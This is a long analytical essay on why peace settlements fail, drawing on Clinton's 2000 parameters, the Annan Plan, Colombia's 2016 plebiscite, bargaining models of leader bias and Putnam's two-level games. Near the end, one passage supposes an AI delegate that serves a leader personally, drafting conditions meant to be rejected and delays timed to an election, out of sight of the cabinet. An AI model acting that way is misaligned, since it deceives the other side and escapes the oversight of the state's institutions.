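Survey respondents cannot authorize a treaty. Cavatorta and colleagues quote Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, saying at the Camp David summit in 2000 that he did "not have a mandate to compromise" over East Jerusalem, because Muslims everywhere would never forgive him. He may have meant it, or he may have been citing a distant public to strengthen his position. Either way, a favourable survey average probably would not have persuaded him.

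Leaders have also made peace without waiting for public support. In *Palestinians Aren't Ready to Make Peace With Israel* (2017), Ghaith al-Omari, a former adviser to Palestinian negotiators, points to Israel's treaties with Egypt in 1979 and Jordan in 1994, which have lasted although few Egyptians or Jordanians view Israel favourably. He thinks President Sadat and King Hussein succeeded because their people accepted them as legitimate leaders, and he says the Palestinian leadership in 2017 lacked that legitimacy. He also argues that the talks suffered when both sides tried to agree about history and future friendship as well as concrete disputes. On this view, a survey of the public can wrongly predict whether a deal will be signed, since a leader may refuse terms the public would tolerate or sign terms it dislikes.

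Polling elites instead of the public would not necessarily give a different answer. The Tami Steinmetz Center for Peace Research's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2017), a joint poll of Israeli and Palestinian elites, found them as divided by ideology and party as the general public. Elites who believed that either society supported two states were willing to speak out in favour, which is a reason to correct common mistaken beliefs about the other side. Late in 2025 Tel Aviv University found that Jewish respondents estimated Palestinian support for negotiations at 15%, less than half the real figure. AI could make such polls cheaper and more frequent. However, the elites polled in 2017 interpreted new information about public support according to their existing ideology.

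### The Clinton Parameters, December 2000

On 23 December 2000, five months after the Camp David summit failed, Clinton presented his own proposals to Israeli and Palestinian negotiators at the White House. Gilead Sher, who later co-wrote the 2022 survey, attended for Israel and al-Omari for the Palestinians, according to the attendance list in the Foundation for Middle East Peace's *Clinton Parameters*.

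*The Clinton Parameters, 23 December 2000* (Indiana University Press) proposed a Palestinian state on 94 to 96% of the West Bank, plus Israeli land equal to another 1 to 3%. Israel would annex blocks containing 80% of the settlers. In Jerusalem, Arab areas would be Palestinian and Jewish areas Israeli. The Palestinians would have sovereignty over the Haram al-Sharif, the compound that Jews call the Temple Mount, and Israel over the Western Wall. An international force would replace the Israeli army, though some Israeli troops could stay in the Jordan Valley for 36 months. Refugees could return to the Palestinian state, and Israel would decide how many to admit to its own territory. Both sides would then declare the conflict over. Clinton said that if they did not accept the offer, it would lapse when he left office four weeks later.

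Neither side accepted or rejected Clinton's proposals outright. Arafat asked for maps, details and clarifications in *Letter from Yasir Arafat to Bill Clinton, 27 December 2000*. The next day Israel's security cabinet accepted the proposals as a basis for discussion, provided that the Palestinians did too. On 1 January the Palestinian team explained why the proposals, without clarification, did not meet the conditions for a permanent peace. Two days later the White House said that both sides had accepted them "with some reservations", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Arafat's Qualified Nod to U.S. Plan Paves Way for Talks* (2001).

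Both sides had large reservations about Clinton's terms. In *Remarks and Questions from the Palestinian Negotiating Team* (Indiana University Press), the team insisted that refugees must be able to choose to return to the homes they had left, and rejected settlement blocks as a principle for drawing the border. In *Israel's Response to Clinton Parameters, January 2001*, Sher wrote that Israel alone must decide on any entry of refugees. He also wanted the Israeli troops in the Jordan Valley to be under Israeli jurisdiction alone, although Clinton had put them under the authority of the international force. If both sides meant what they wrote about refugees, they could not have agreed on that issue. But the letters were part of a negotiation, and each side had reason to ask for more than it needed.

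Some Palestinian objections were that the terms were worse than they looked. The proposal had no map, and the team complained that Israel did not count Jerusalem, the "no-man's land" or the Dead Sea as part of the territory being divided. If the uncounted areas made up a tenth of the whole, 95% of the rest would be only 85.5% of the whole. The land offered in exchange was desert near Gaza, and the team said Israel was dumping toxic waste on some of it. Other objections came from distrust. Arafat wrote that an earlier mechanism for the return of displaced Palestinians had let nobody back because Israel could veto each decision, and the team cited Israel's record of breaking signed agreements. The objection about the refugees' right of return may have been one of principle, which no compensation could have overcome.

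An AI that finds terms could have helped here, because the parties knew the principles but not the border. The Palestinian team wrote that all the settlements covered only about 2% of the West Bank, while Sher argued that the land Clinton offered Israel was too small to hold 80% of the settlers. An AI could have drawn thousands of borders from census and land records, found the smallest annexation that met Clinton's criteria and counted the Palestinian villages on the Israeli side of each line. It could have done this with and without the disputed areas in a day or two, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks that Clinton did not have.

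AI would have added less on the holy sites and the refugees. Clinton thought the remaining disagreements on these issues were more about wording than practical realities, and the negotiators already had several wordings to choose from. AI could have written more, but each side objected to what the words would concede. It might also have drafted stronger guarantees, but it could not have made Israel's promises more credible.

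Talks resumed in January at Taba, Egypt, and ended without agreement. At the closing press conference, reported in MEMRI's *Palestinian Reports on the Taba Negotiations* (2001), the Israeli foreign minister, Shlomo Ben Ami, said that the two sides had never been closer. Abu Alaa', who led the Palestinian delegation, said that removing the ambiguity had made the gap clearer than ever. Israeli voters replaced the government on 6 February.

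When pollsters later asked about the same package in December 2004, shortly after Arafat's death, 64% of Israelis and 54% of Palestinians supported it, but Palestinian support fell to 46% within a year, according to Ynetnews. The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *Joint Israeli-Palestinian Poll, December 2013* (2013) notes that this was the only time since 2003 that a majority of both peoples supported it. Neither government signed anything during that time. The terms stayed largely constant, so support probably changed because people's hopes that the other side would deliver changed.

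### The Annan Plan for Cyprus, April 2004

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. The Greek Cypriots control the south and the internationally recognized republic, while only Turkey recognizes the Turkish Cypriot state in the north. In February 2004 the leaders of both communities agreed to let the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, fill in any terms they could not settle, and to put the result to a vote in each community. This guaranteed that the negotiations would produce a complete plan.

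Annan completed the fifth version of his plan on 31 March. It would replace the two administrations with a federation of two states. The Turkish Cypriot state would shrink from about 36% of the island to about 29%, and many displaced Greek Cypriots would get their homes back. Others would receive part of their property and compensation for the rest. Turkey's garrison of roughly 35,000 would fall in stages to 650. Britain, Greece and Turkey would keep their rights as guarantors under the 1960 treaty that Turkey had used to justify its invasion. Many settlers from Turkey could stay.

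On 24 April, 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted yes and 76% of Greek Cypriots voted no. The Greek Cypriot vote alone was enough to void the plan. The Turkish Cypriot leader, Rauf Denktash, and the Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, had both urged a no vote, but only the Greek Cypriots followed that advice.

The European Union had weakened the Greek Cypriots' incentive to compromise by deciding to admit Cyprus on 1 May even without a settlement. For example, a Greek Cypriot who valued the plan at 60 and the old division at 50 would vote yes, but if she valued division inside the EU at 65, she would vote no. The Turkish Cypriots had the opposite incentive, because the plan was their way into the EU. So the plan may have been outside the bargaining range even if nobody was hostile to compromise as such. Annan, however, told the Security Council that the Greek Cypriots had rejected the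 solution itself and not merely a blueprint, and he questioned whether they were ready to share power.

Distrust also explains much of the vote. The Greek Cypriots would have dissolved their recognized state at once, while Turkey would have handed over land and withdrawn its troops over several years. AKEL, the largest Greek Cypriot party, asked for a delay to obtain stronger guarantees. Three days before the vote, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have provided a new UN security operation, and AKEL called for a no vote. Thirteen years later, talks at Crans-Montana in Switzerland collapsed with Turkish troops and guarantees still among the main disputes.

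Most voters did not know the terms well either. The plan and its annexed laws ran to some 9,000 pages, and voters had 24 days to consider them. An AI could have told each household whether and when it would recover its house, and what it would be paid if it did not. This might have won votes, since research cited by Cavatorta and colleagues found that direct benefits such as compensation increased support for an agreement among Greek and Turkish Cypriots. But the information would also have shown some families that they stood to lose.

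The Greek Cypriots' rejection of this plan does not prove that they would have rejected every other plan. Because 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted yes, the terms could have been improved somewhat for the Greek Cypriots, and an AI could have estimated by how much. But the disputed terms also needed Turkey's consent, and the UN could not reverse the EU's decision. The Greek Cypriots most needed a reason to think that Turkey would withdraw on schedule, and redrafting the plan could not have provided that by itself.

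### Colombia's plebiscite, October 2016

In Colombia, the government and the FARC, a guerrilla army that had been fighting since the 1960s, signed a 297-page accord on 26 September 2016 after four years of negotiations in Havana. The FARC would give up its weapons under UN supervision and become a political party with ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms. Commanders who confessed fully to serious crimes would face five to eight years of restricted liberty instead of prison. The state promised land reform and help for farmers who stopped growing coca.

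President Juan Manuel Santos asked voters to approve the accord, although the constitution did not require it. On 2 October they rejected it by 50.2% to 49.8%, a margin of fewer than 54,000 votes, with turnout below 38%. A hurricane had kept many people at home on the Caribbean coast, where support was strong. The margin was so small that almost any factor could have decided the result.

Some people who voted no opposed any deal that let the FARC's leaders escape prison or enter Congress. Others doubted that the FARC would give up its wealth, or objected to particular clauses. Some had been misled. Juan Carlos Vélez, who managed the no campaign for the party of former president Álvaro Uribe, told the newspaper *La República* that the campaign had stopped explaining the accord and set out to make people vote angry.

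Many of the places that had suffered most from the war voted yes. In Bojayá, where a FARC mortar killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in 2002, about 96% did. Cavatorta and colleagues cite Colombian research that found more support for negotiations in high-conflict areas, and suggest that people there had more to gain from peace. Among Israelis, by contrast, exposure to violence was associated with less willingness to compromise. The difference may be due to what people expected a deal to change, since Colombian villagers could expect the local fighting to stop.

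The government then sorted several hundred objections from the no campaign into 57 themes, and the negotiators agreed on a new text by 12 November. It required the FARC to declare its assets and hand them over to compensate victims. It also removed foreign judges from the special court, defined more exactly where convicted commanders would be confined, and gave stronger assurances to landowners. The FARC kept its seats in Congress, and its commanders still avoided prison. Santos did not risk a second plebiscite. Congress approved the revised accord on 29 and 30 November with no votes against, because Uribe's party refused to take part.

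The FARC accepted a revision with worse terms for itself within six weeks, which shows that a rejected deal need not be the best one available. An AI could have done much of the work of revision before the plebiscite by interviewing thousands of likely no voters, matching their objections to clauses and testing replacements with both delegations. The vote was so close that a text improved in this way might well have passed.

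On prison and political office, the negotiators had no similar room to compromise. Uribe wanted real punishment for the FARC's leaders, but those leaders had to sign the accord. An AI would have identified this conflict quickly but would not have removed it. Nobody knows whether the no voters would have accepted the second accord, because the government asked Congress to approve it instead of holding another referendum. In 2018 the no voters helped to elect Iván Duque, a senator from Uribe's party who had campaigned for a no. The following year he sent the law governing the special court back to Congress with objections to six of its articles, but the Constitutional Court set the objections aside.

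## Who gains when a conflict continues?

A settlement that benefits a country can harm the leader who has to sign it. A president who makes peace may lose office or face a court for what she did during the war. Bargaining theory usually treats each country as a single decision-maker, which hides the leader's separate interests. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) therefore adds differences between the incentives of leaders and their populations to Fearon's three causes of bargaining failure.

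### The leader's share of gains and losses

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli measure this difference with a ratio they call political bias. It is the share of a war's spoils the leader would get, divided by the share of the country's wealth she has at risk. A president who controls 10% of the wealth and would take 30% of anything her country won has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the whole country would. The spoils can include glory, power or a better chance of re-election. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

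Suppose that war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and that the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. The president's country has wealth w and wins with probability p, and its rival has wealth W. A president with bias b wants war if

b × p × G × W > (C + (1 − p) × G) × w

The left side is the spoils the country can expect, multiplied by her bias, and the right side is what it can expect to lose.

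In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain is therefore 20, and its expected loss, including the cost of fighting, is 30. A president's bias is her share of the gains divided by her share of the losses, so she wants war if her bias is above 1.5. The country as a whole would lose 10 on average, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid war.

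The rival can offer the president's country a payment to avoid war. Jackson and Morelli assume that she gets the same share of this payment as she would of the spoils. With a bias of 3, she expects to gain 30% of 20, or 6, from war and to lose 10% of 30, or 3, so war is worth 3 to her. A payment of 10 is also worth 3 to her, and that is the most an unbiased rival will pay. But if she would take 40% of the spoils, her bias is 4, war is worth 5 to her, and she needs a payment of 12.5. This is more than the rival will pay, so no payment can prevent the war, even though the two countries would save 20 between them by not fighting. As her bias rises, her country's losses matter less to her, and the payment she needs approaches 20, the full expected value of the spoils.

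Smaller biases on both sides have the same effect. A rival leader with a bias of 1.25 would pay at most 5, and the president would accept that only if her own bias were 2 or lower.

These calculations assume that a country keeps the peace once it has been paid. Without that assumption, a larger payment can be worse than a smaller one. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 10 strengthens the receiving country so much that its leader attacks anyway, while a payment of 8 preserves the peace. An AI would be useful here if it could estimate how a payment would change the odds of winning.

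Davis, in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, objects that if peace is better for the country, its citizens should be able to compensate whoever would have profited from war. With a bias of 4, the president gets 4 from a payment of 10, but she wants 5. Her compatriots would get the other 6 and would expect to lose 15 in a war, so they could easily give her 1 more. Davis shows that if compensation had no drawbacks, war's beneficiaries could be a thousand times as influential as its victims without causing a war. Political bias therefore matters when compensation has drawbacks, for example because taxes waste money or voters would be outraged to see arms manufacturers paid for staying at peace.

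The rival could also pay the president personally. She would accept slightly more than 5, and the rival would pay up to 10. Jackson and Morelli note that direct payments would make peace easier to buy but would not prevent every war. If the president would keep all the spoils, for instance, war would be worth 17 to her, which is more than the rival would pay.

### Why a country might choose a hawk

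Unbiased citizens may still want a biased leader. In the same example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased rival, whereas two unbiased leaders would keep the peace and pay nothing. If both countries choose leaders with a bias of 3, they go to war. Jackson and Morelli find that when payments are possible and countries choose their leaders' biases strategically, at least one country chooses a biased leader.

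With full information, the other country's best reply is usually to choose a leader who will pay, which keeps the peace. Uncertainty makes the strategy more dangerous. Suppose G is 0.4 with 90% probability and 0.6 otherwise, and one country picks its leader first. If that leader has a bias of 3, the country collects 10 with 90% probability and otherwise fights a war in which it loses 10 on average, so its average gain is 8. A leader with a bias of 2 always keeps the peace but collects only 5.5 on average. The citizens do better with the more warlike leader, even though they will sometimes have to fight a war they would rather avoid.

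Jackson and Morelli's result suggests that principals will be tempted to give their AI agents tougher instructions than they mean, although Jackson and Morelli did not study AI agents. A cabinet that would accept 80% of a river's flow could tell its delegate to treat anything below 90% as worse than no deal. This is much easier than electing a hawk, and an intent-aligned agent would comply. If both governments did this, their agents could deadlock over deals that both cabinets would have accepted, which is the clash of commitments that Clifton warns about.

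Giving a delegate tough instructions works only if the other side believes them. A cabinet can quickly change its delegate's mandate and must still authorize any agreement, so the rival may wait for the delegates to fail and then approach the ministers. Technology that let each side inspect the other's agent would make tough instructions more believable, and so more tempting to give.

### What leaders lose when they lose office

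What happens to leaders after they lose office depends heavily on how they leave, which many theories overlook by assuming that leaders simply want to stay in office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8% of leaders who left in a regular manner, under their country's normal rules, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left in an irregular manner, such as a coup. A leader with a 50% chance of losing office therefore has about a 4% risk of punishment if she would leave by the rules and a 40% risk if she would leave by force. A concession that angers the army can put her in much greater danger without making her more likely to lose office.

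Fear of punishment can make it rational for a leader to continue a losing war. Suppose a general has a 60% chance of being overthrown if he settles now. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of a victory that keeps him safe and an 80% chance of a worse defeat, which carries a 70% chance of overthrow. Fighting on reduces his risk to 56%, although his country will probably lose more. Goemans's earlier work used leaders' expected fates to explain why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after they realized they were losing. Their overall chance of losing office could not explain this decision.

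A new war can also help a leader control his own army. In 1978 Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, faced a mutiny among his soldiers and sent troops into Tanzania to pursue rebels who had fled there. According to accounts that Goemans cites, Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where there had been no fighting, and concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and tried to make them look like battle casualties. But the Tanzanians drove Amin from power the following year.

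Goemans reports that international conflict barely affects a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly affects the risk of irregular removal. This implies that diversionary war, in which leaders fight abroad to protect their position at home, makes sense mainly for leaders who fear a coup. In the model Debs and Goemans present in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), leaders can concede more when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on their survival in office and when losing office is less dangerous. Both conditions apply more to democratic leaders, which may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

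Chiozza and Goemans, in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), conclude that war can be inefficient for a country without being inefficient for its leader. But war does not reliably keep leaders in power. Goemans notes that the same research found victory did not significantly lengthen leaders' time in office, and Winston Churchill lost an election within months of defeating Germany.

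The evidence on diversionary war is mixed. Goemans cites one study that found no significant link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force, and another in which low support for the British prime minister's party predicted more conflict. The political scientist Patrick James complained in 1987 that "seldom has so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice". Chiozza and Goemans (2004) partly blame the methods used, because most studies compare countries year by year instead of comparing leaders, and few consider that conflict and time in office may affect each other. When they allowed for that possibility in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), they found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis.

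The contrast between 8% and 80% doesn't show how much a peace agreement would change any particular leader's risk. Countries that have coups may also treat former leaders harshly for other reasons. Much of this research is about who starts conflicts, so it is only indirect evidence about who refuses to end them.

### Little time left in office

A leader who settles a conflict usually loses political support at once and benefits only later. If a treaty loses a president 10 points of support now and gains her 3 in each later year, she is still 4 points down after two years and needs four years to come out ahead. A president with two years left in office may therefore prefer to leave the problem to her successor, even if she fully expects the treaty to work.

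Term limits offer a partial test of how leaders behave when they have little time left. In *War and the Reelection Motive*, Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013) used data on militarized disputes and on 48 democracies with term limits, and found that leaders in their final terms were more likely to initiate international conflict than leaders who could still run again. One explanation is that needing to win votes restrains leaders. However, leaders usually reach a final term because voters have already re-elected them, so they may be more experienced or confident than first-term leaders, which could account for some of the difference.

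A final term can also free a leader to compromise. Santos signed the Colombian accord in his second and last term, when he no longer had to worry about re-election. Evidence from term limits suggests that leaders who do not face voters again take more military risks, but it does not show that they refuse more settlements.

### Spoilers

Some leaders and armed groups try to wreck a peace process because peace threatens their power, interests or beliefs. The political scientist Stephen Stedman called them spoilers in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), and argued that mediators should base their response on what the spoiler wants.

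| Type | What it wants | What Stedman thought it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Specific things, such as recognition, security for its followers or a share of power | Meeting those demands, if the other parties can accept them |
| Greedy | More or less, depending on the costs and risks | Clear rules, with rewards for keeping them and penalties for breaking them |
| Total | Complete power, whatever the cost | Force, or a peace process that goes ahead without it |

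In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO delayed the peace process while demanding money and security. The United Nations set up a fund to help RENAMO become a political party. RENAMO took part in the 1994 election and accepted defeat. Concessions failed in Angola, where the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi returned to war after losing the 1992 election. The war continued, with interruptions, until government troops killed him in 2002. His movement signed a ceasefire six weeks later.

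Critics have two main objections to Stedman's approach. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major, in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007), argue that a group's behaviour depends more on its opportunities than on its type. On this view, a weak group may accept a modest settlement and then demand everything once it is strong enough to win. The other objection is that "spoiler" is a judgement about whose peace process deserves support. Governments can use the word to dismiss opponents who have good reasons to reject a deal, and Greek Cypriots who voted against the Annan Plan would have resented the label. Spoilers also bluff about their aims, and a total spoiler may pretend to have limited aims while it rearms. An AI that classified groups from their past behaviour could misclassify them too, and a wrong label could lead mediators to attack a group they could have satisfied.

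### Netanyahu and the Gaza ceasefire

The argument over Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's motives in the Gaza war shows how hard it is to separate a leader's interests from the country's. He was on trial on charges of bribery, fraud and breach of trust, which he denied. His coalition held 64 of the 120 seats in parliament, and its far-right ministers Itamar Ben-Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich threatened to bring it down if he made a deal that ended the war.

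Critics of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, including many relatives of the hostages in Gaza, said that he delayed a ceasefire to save his government. In *How Netanyahu Prolonged the War in Gaza to Stay in Power* (2025), the New York Times Magazine reported that he abandoned a truce proposal at a cabinet meeting in April 2024 after his finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, threatened to bring down the government. Netanyahu denied that politics had guided him. He blamed Hamas for the failure of the talks and said that Israel had to hold the corridor between Gaza and Egypt to stop Hamas from rearming. His defenders add that an early truce might have prevented Israel from killing Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, and crippling Hezbollah, Hamas's ally in Lebanon.

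In January 2025 Israel accepted a ceasefire that closely resembled the one President Biden had presented the previous May. A party with four seats had since joined Netanyahu's coalition, so he kept 62 seats when Ben-Gvir's party walked out. This supports the critics, because without the new party the walkout would have left him with 58 seats and no majority. But Israel's enemies were also much weaker than in May, and Donald Trump, who was about to take office, was pressing for a deal. These changes would explain the decision just as well if Netanyahu had cared only about security. He may have had both motives, and perhaps did not know himself which was stronger.

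### Exits and obstruction

A leader might confide to her AI delegate that she could accept the border but fears prison. The delegate could then search for terms that protect her as well as her country, such as an amnesty, a safe place to live abroad or secure pensions for her officers. The other side could give up much less this way than through a larger national concession, just as the president in Jackson and Morelli's model wanted 5 for herself but 12.5 for her country.

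Promises to protect leaders who give up power are difficult to guarantee. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in 2003 and went into exile in Nigeria. Less than three years later, Nigeria agreed to give him up, and a UN-backed court eventually sentenced him to 50 years in prison. An honest AI adviser would have to tell a leader considering a similar deal about this case. Those who grant immunity also take a risk. Ali Abdullah Saleh gave up the presidency of Yemen in 2012 in return for immunity, stayed in the country, and later joined the Houthi rebels who drove out his successor. An AI could compare such cases and suggest better safeguards, perhaps by making immunity depend on staying out of politics. It could not bind a future government or court to honour them, and the victims of the war might reasonably object to any immunity.

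An early pardon in return for a ceasefire might have shortened the war if Netanyahu's critics are right, but if his own account is right, it would have weakened the courts and gained nothing. He asked Israel's president for a pardon in November 2025, a month after another ceasefire took effect. An AI that he trusted might have been able to determine in 2024 whether a pardon was worth offering, but it would have needed his permission to tell anyone.

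The same loyalty can help a leader who wants the conflict to continue. She could ask her delegate for conditions that sound reasonable but the adversary will almost certainly reject, or for a series of objections timed to delay a decision until after an election. The delegate could also collect real violations by the adversary and build a persuasive case against trusting it. Leaders have long asked their staff for this kind of help, but human staff can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Netanyahu's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, voted against keeping troops in the corridor, and the public soon learned of it.

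An AI that helps in this way is doing its job if it works for the president personally. If it works for the state, however, she is only one of the people entitled to instruct it, and her cabinet or parliament could demand to see what terms it found and what she told it to do with them. A president who prefers war to every deal the adversary would accept has a strong reason to use an agent that answers only to her.

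## How do domestic politics block an agreement that negotiators accept?

A leader who wants a settlement may be unable to get it approved at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with each other to reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each takes it home for ratification, which for Putnam includes any decision the agreement needs to take effect. Some ratifiers vote, as US senators do on treaties. Trade unions can defeat a government's deal with its creditors by refusing to cooperate, and in 1930 Japan's military had a special say over a naval treaty.

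A side's win-set is the set of all agreements that would be ratified at home in a yes-or-no vote. Both sides must ratify the same text, so an agreement is possible only where their win-sets overlap. If one parliament amends a clause, the negotiators have to go back to the other side.

In the dispute between states A and B, both would rather accept any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 units than go to war. If A's legislature rejects anything below 65, the range shrinks to 65 to 70. Negotiators who split the difference would then give A 67.5 instead of 60, so the legislature's stubbornness helps A. But if B's ratifiers also refuse to let A have more than 60, no deal can pass, even though both negotiators would accept anything from 50 to 70.

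Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to cheat on an agreement, from involuntary defection, in which it means to keep its word but cannot get the agreement ratified. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress did not approve the change. Inspectors and penalties can discourage cheating, but they do little when a parliament rejects the agreement. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of defection has occurred, because a government that wants to back out can blame its parliament.

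Disagreement at home can also make a deal easier. Suppose 45% of country A's voters would accept only treaty X, 45% would accept only treaty Y, and 10% would accept either. Each treaty would pass with 55%. If 90% accepted only X, Y could not pass, and A's negotiator would have one possible deal instead of two. A cabinet that fixes its AI delegate's mandate in advance could therefore rule out a treaty that its voters would have approved.

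International bargaining can even create a domestic majority for a policy that lacked one. At the Bonn summit in 1978, West Germany promised extra spending worth 1% of its national income, and the United States promised to end controls on domestic oil prices. Each policy already had supporters in its own government, but too few to win. Linking the two policies let negotiators offer domestic opponents benefits that no domestic vote could have provided, such as faster growth abroad and more jobs in export industries. The governments kept almost all of their promises. An AI could search for similar links, which change ratifiers' options without changing their preferences.

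### Does a tied hand help?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain strength from being visibly unable to concede. Later scholars named this the Schelling conjecture, and A's gain of 7.5 units is an example. During the Panama Canal Treaty negotiations in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result.

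The advantage a negotiator gets from domestic constraints depends on how constrained the other side is. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) presents a model in which a heavily constrained negotiator gains at the expense of one whose constraint is low or medium. If the negotiators lack information, the opposite can happen.

A's legislature can benefit A even if it sometimes causes a war. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B is the tougher type, which will let A have no more than 62, and that the negotiators always split the available range evenly. Without the legislature, A gets 60 from the flexible B and 56 from the tough one, or 59.2 on average. With the legislature, A gets 67.5 from the flexible B but goes to war with the tough one, an outcome worth 50 to A, so its average is 64. A would do better without the legislature only if the chance of facing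 the tough B exceeded about 56%.

In Putnam's account, ratifiers compare the proposed deal with no deal. Humphreys notes in *Strategic Ratification* that a rejection often reopens the talks, as it did in Colombia. Ratifiers who expect this may turn down a deal they like in the hope of a better one. In Humphreys's model, this power strengthens their negotiator in a wide range of disputes where the status quo is harmful, even if the ratifiers prefer every possible deal to the status quo.

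The evidence from real negotiations is weaker than the theory. During the talks on the EU's failed constitution, some governments announced referendums and others did not, which allows a comparison. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, measured how far the last changes to the text moved it towards each of the 25 governments' positions. Countries that had announced a referendum gained 1.11 points on average and the others 0.94, a negligible difference in so small a sample. Among the countries that had announced one, those with sceptical voters gained more than countries without a referendum, and those with supportive voters gained less. This makes sense, because a referendum is a threat only if voters might say no. However, the pattern disappeared when Hug and Schulz used a different measure of gains in the final talks.

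The Dutch government announced its referendum on the European Union's constitutional treaty in September 2003, while the treaty was still under negotiation. Dutch voters rejected the finished text in June 2005, three days after French voters had done the same. The treaty never took effect, so the Dutch lost anything the planned referendum had gained them in the negotiations.

In a study of the EU's earlier Amsterdam Treaty, Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that the most successful governments had hawkish parliaments and were moderately divided, while highly divided governments did poorly. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, note that earlier case studies gave the simple version of the theory little general support. Reiter (2025) makes a more sweeping criticism in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book *Untied Hands*, where he argues that states do not tie their hands to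 make threats of war more credible. He writes about crises, so his argument does not settle whether a parliament that already has to approve a treaty helps its negotiators.

### More veto players, further apart

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart. According to a textbook chapter also titled *Veto Players*, parties typically gain a veto when they join a governing coalition, as the far-right parties in Netanyahu's government did in practice.

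In the river dispute, suppose that the upstream state now releases 60% of the flow and that each party in its coalition votes for the current or proposed amount, whichever is closer to its ideal. A party whose ideal is 80% will accept an increase to anything up to 100%, and a party whose ideal is 70% will accept an increase to anything up to 80%, so together they can agree to release up to 80%. If a party whose ideal is 62% joins, the limit falls to 64%. If a party whose ideal is 55% joins, no increase can pass. A party whose ideal is 75% would make no difference, because it would accept every increase that the 70% party accepts. Adding a veto player therefore matters most when it disagrees with the existing ones.

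Large treaties face this problem in every country. If 25 countries each had an independent 97% chance of ratifying a treaty, the chance that all of them would ratify it would be only 47%.

One solution is to remove whatever the veto players dislike. The draft of the Amsterdam Treaty covered 79 issues, and Hug and König calculate that seven of the 15 governments preferred no new treaty to the full draft. The negotiators dropped changes on 39 issues. By the same calculation, every government then preferred the treaty to the status quo, although Britain only just did. Belgium and Italy, which wanted closer integration, got less than the draft had offered them. Hug and König had no data on how much each government cared about each issue, so they counted all 79 equally.

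### What the public punishes

Most international agreements never go to a formal vote. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that voters instead hold leaders accountable for them at the next election. A president who can sign an agreement alone may still refuse because she expects voters to remove her for signing it.

Voters may also dislike a deal that reflects the real balance of power. In a survey experiment by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager (2016), summarised in *Fairness and Foreign Rhetoric Push Leaders Toward War*, respondents judged how a president's approval would change in hypothetical disputes. Approval tended to be higher for equitable divisions. If the leader's share fell below a fairness threshold, fighting became more attractive relative to compromise. Answers about hypothetical disputes may not predict how people would react to a real war, but the results suggest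 one reason B's ratifiers might refuse to let A have more than 60. They may think any share below 40 is unfair to B, even though A has the stronger army.

Aggressive rhetoric from the foreign leader also increased the approval that a president could expect from fighting and made compromise less rewarding. A negotiator who makes a defiant speech to show that she cannot concede may therefore make it harder for her opponent to concede too. Putnam adds that such speeches can permanently harden opinion at home and make a later compromise harder to ratify.

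Punishing a leader for retreating can be reasonable. In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) worked out which punishments would serve citizens best. In their model, citizens should always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, because this discourages leaders from starting crises they do not intend to see through. Whether citizens should punish her more for backing down than for going to war depends on the status quo and the costs of war. Voters who punish for these reasons would not necessarily become more forgiving if they were better informed.

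### Getting a finished text approved

If each member of a legislature could amend a trade agreement to protect an industry at home, foreign governments would have little reason to make their best offer. After the dispute over the American Selling Price, Congress passed the Trade Act of 1974, which guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on finished trade agreements, without amendments. This procedure, now called trade promotion authority, requires only a simple majority in each chamber, while a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. In return, Congress demanded more influence during the talks, and the law set up committees through which industries could advise the negotiators. Putnam describes this as a way of making interest groups face the consequences of their own demands.

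The most recent version, which Congress passed in 2015, lapsed in July 2021. While it was in force, Congress still bargained over finished agreements. Democrats in the House of Representatives delayed a vote on the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada until December 2019, when both countries accepted stronger enforcement of labour rules and other changes. The House then approved it by 385 votes to 41.

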